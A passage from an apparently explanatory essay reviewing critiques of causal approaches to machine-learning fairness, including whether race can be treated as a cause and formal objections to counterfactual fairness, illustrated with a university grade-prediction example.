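Carey also points out that the theorem guarantees knowledge of what interventions would do, but not of counterfactuals. A response incentive requires counterfactual knowledge because it compares the same case in two different worlds. The theorem also fits poorly with an ordinary predictor that learns from a single population. The pneumonia networks scored well at the hospitals that supplied their training images without having to handle any shift, so they did not need to separate signs of disease from signs of the hospital.

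Watching a system's behaviour doesn't fill the gap either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, shows that even if we assume a system acts on an internal model of the world, its past behaviour gives only bounds on how it will behave in a new environment. The university faces a simple version of this problem. As long as the clerk is careful, testing on real applications can't show whether the model reads the name or the code. To find out, the university has to feed the model a deliberately mistyped code.

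Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject explaining behaviour by an optimal strategy. They argue that the strategy is often impossible to compute, and that a model whose weights are only slightly off may behave in ways a person would not recognise as pursuing the goal. They mainly object to inferring a system's goal from its behaviour, such as whether a mouse in a maze wants cheese in general or one particular piece. This objection matters little for a grade predictor, because its developers chose the loss function and can write it down. The point about slightly imperfect weights does apply, and only tests of the trained model can address it.

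They also object that these diagrams usually include a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. Applicants aren't passive, and if families learn that the model rewards the good high school, some will move house to get in. The prediction rule will then start to influence its own inputs, and the grade diagram has no arrow for this effect.

Miller, Milli and Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a classifier to encourage people to improve, rather than game it, requires solving a causal inference problem. The university could see the same link between school and grades whether the good school teaches better or merely attracts rich students, as in the income example. Rewarding the school encourages families to move house to get in, but the move raises grades only if the school teaches better.

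Their theorem is about incentives for the people a model is used to judge. It does not show that inferring every kind of incentive requires causal assumptions. A developer with records of race can estimate its value of information without a causal diagram, by training one model with race and one without it. But whether a predictor *responds* to race does depend on the arrows in the diagram.

### Can race be a cause?

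The diagrams represent race as a variable that an intervention could change while leaving the person's noise terms alone. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu are among the critics who think this makes no sense. They argue that race is a social position, partly made up of the neighbourhoods, schools and treatment that come with it, so a person's race couldn't be switched, as eye colour could, while everything else about them stayed the same.

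Hu's *Direct Effects*, published by Phenomenal World in 2020, starts with the problem that the size of a direct effect depends on which nodes a researcher draws. Suppose race affects wages partly because employers steer Black and white workers into different kinds of jobs. Two researchers who agree about every fact will get different amounts of "direct" discrimination if only one of them draws the kind of job as a separate node. That researcher counts the steering as an indirect effect of race, while the other counts it as part of the direct effect. A researcher who adds enough nodes can make the direct effect disappear.

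The choice of which nodes to include is a serious problem for the path-specific measures, which depend on where the analyst divides up the paths. It matters less for the response criterion. For example, adding a node for neighbourhood between race and high school still leaves a directed path from race to the prediction, so the conclusion stays the same.

Hu's deeper objection does apply to the response criterion. An intervention replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged. Hu asks why anyone should expect the others to stay the same where race is involved. If Black and white Americans had the same distribution of wealth, would race still affect policing as it does now, and would being Black even mean the same thing? For the university, the corresponding question is whether the good school would still have a 90% pass rate in a society where race had no bearing on who attended it.

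It is also unclear who an applicant's counterpart would be. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…*, quotes an example from Hu about Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there to allow for the usual gap between Black and white pupils, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer could treat Jamal fairly compared with one Greg and unfairly compared with another. The grade example hid this difficulty by giving each applicant an unobservable rank that determined which school they would have attended in either group.

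Hu's complaint is that nobody can say exactly what would differ if someone's race were different. One reply is that a cause doesn't have to be something people can change, since the moon causes the tides and nobody can move it. That answers the complaint that changing someone's race is impractical, but it doesn't answer Hu's, because physicists can say exactly what would differ if the moon were elsewhere.

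A better reply is to study something more specific, such as the name on a CV. One reader who responded to Hullman suggested that race in such an experiment just is whatever the employer can detect. Another reader showed what this misses with the example of an employer who bans afros for everyone. Changing an applicant's apparent race while keeping the hairstyle fixed would reveal nothing, but the rule plainly burdens Black applicants more. Hu accepts that CV experiments provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they define it. Researchers give Greg and Jamal identical qualifications but don't match their favourite colours, because they have already made a moral judgement about which differences should matter to an employer.

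The university could similarly replace the race node with the causes it suspects, such as where a student grew up or which schools would admit them. "What if this student had grown up across town?" is a much clearer question than "What if this student had been white?", but it is also narrower, and the university would have to justify its choice of nodes. Measures that only compare groups, such as introduced total variation, don't require a counterfactual.

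Hullman's post also reports that the computer scientist Zach Lipton has a more general doubt. He thinks causal methods are oversold in machine learning because their assumptions are so hard to support in data with many variables. This seems right for medical images. The X-ray diagram had one node for "marks" and one for "anatomy", but no one can sort 50,000 pixels into the two.

### If the diagram is right, is the standard any good?

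Two formal criticisms accept the causal model and attack counterfactual fairness and its relatives as rules for making decisions.

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues prove that when a decision rule satisfies the popular causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. Under one prominent definition, a college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

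In the grade example, suppose the predictor receives race and high school, and the university requires counterfactual fairness. An applicant from group 0 who attended the weaker school might, in group 1, have attended either school. The predictor must therefore give this applicant the same prediction as group 1 applicants from either school. Someone from group 0 who attended the good school would also have attended it in group 1, and so must get that prediction too. All four kinds of applicant therefore get the same prediction regardless of race or school, and the most accurate choice is 0.74, the overall pass rate.

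The result depends on what the predictor receives. In the red-car example, an insurer given race as an input could subtract its effect from redness and still tell careful drivers from aggressive ones. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a prediction may accept a loss of both accuracy and diversity to prevent it. The criticism is strongest against making causal fairness a hard constraint, and it doesn't count against using a diagram to find out what a model is likely to depend on.

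Rosenblatt and Witter object that causal modelling is unnecessary. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), they argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, and that a simple modification makes any algorithm with equal distributions counterfactually fair. The first claim is easy to see when nothing in the diagram influences the attribute. The groups then differ only because of the attribute, so if changing it would alter nobody's prediction, both groups must have the same distribution of predictions.

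But the argument fails if the attribute shares a cause with an input. The shop that predicted festival spending from dialect was counterfactually fair with respect to religion, yet its predictions were higher on average for followers, because region influenced both dialect and religion. Ricardo Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, also rejected the equivalence in a 2024 reply. Even if two groups have the same distribution of predictions, changing a person's group could still change their prediction. Suppose a predictor knew each applicant's rank and returned that rank for group 1 but 1 minus the rank for group 0. Both groups would get the same spread of predictions, but the prediction for an applicant with a rank of 0.1 would change from 0.1 to 0.9 if they moved from group 1 to group 0.
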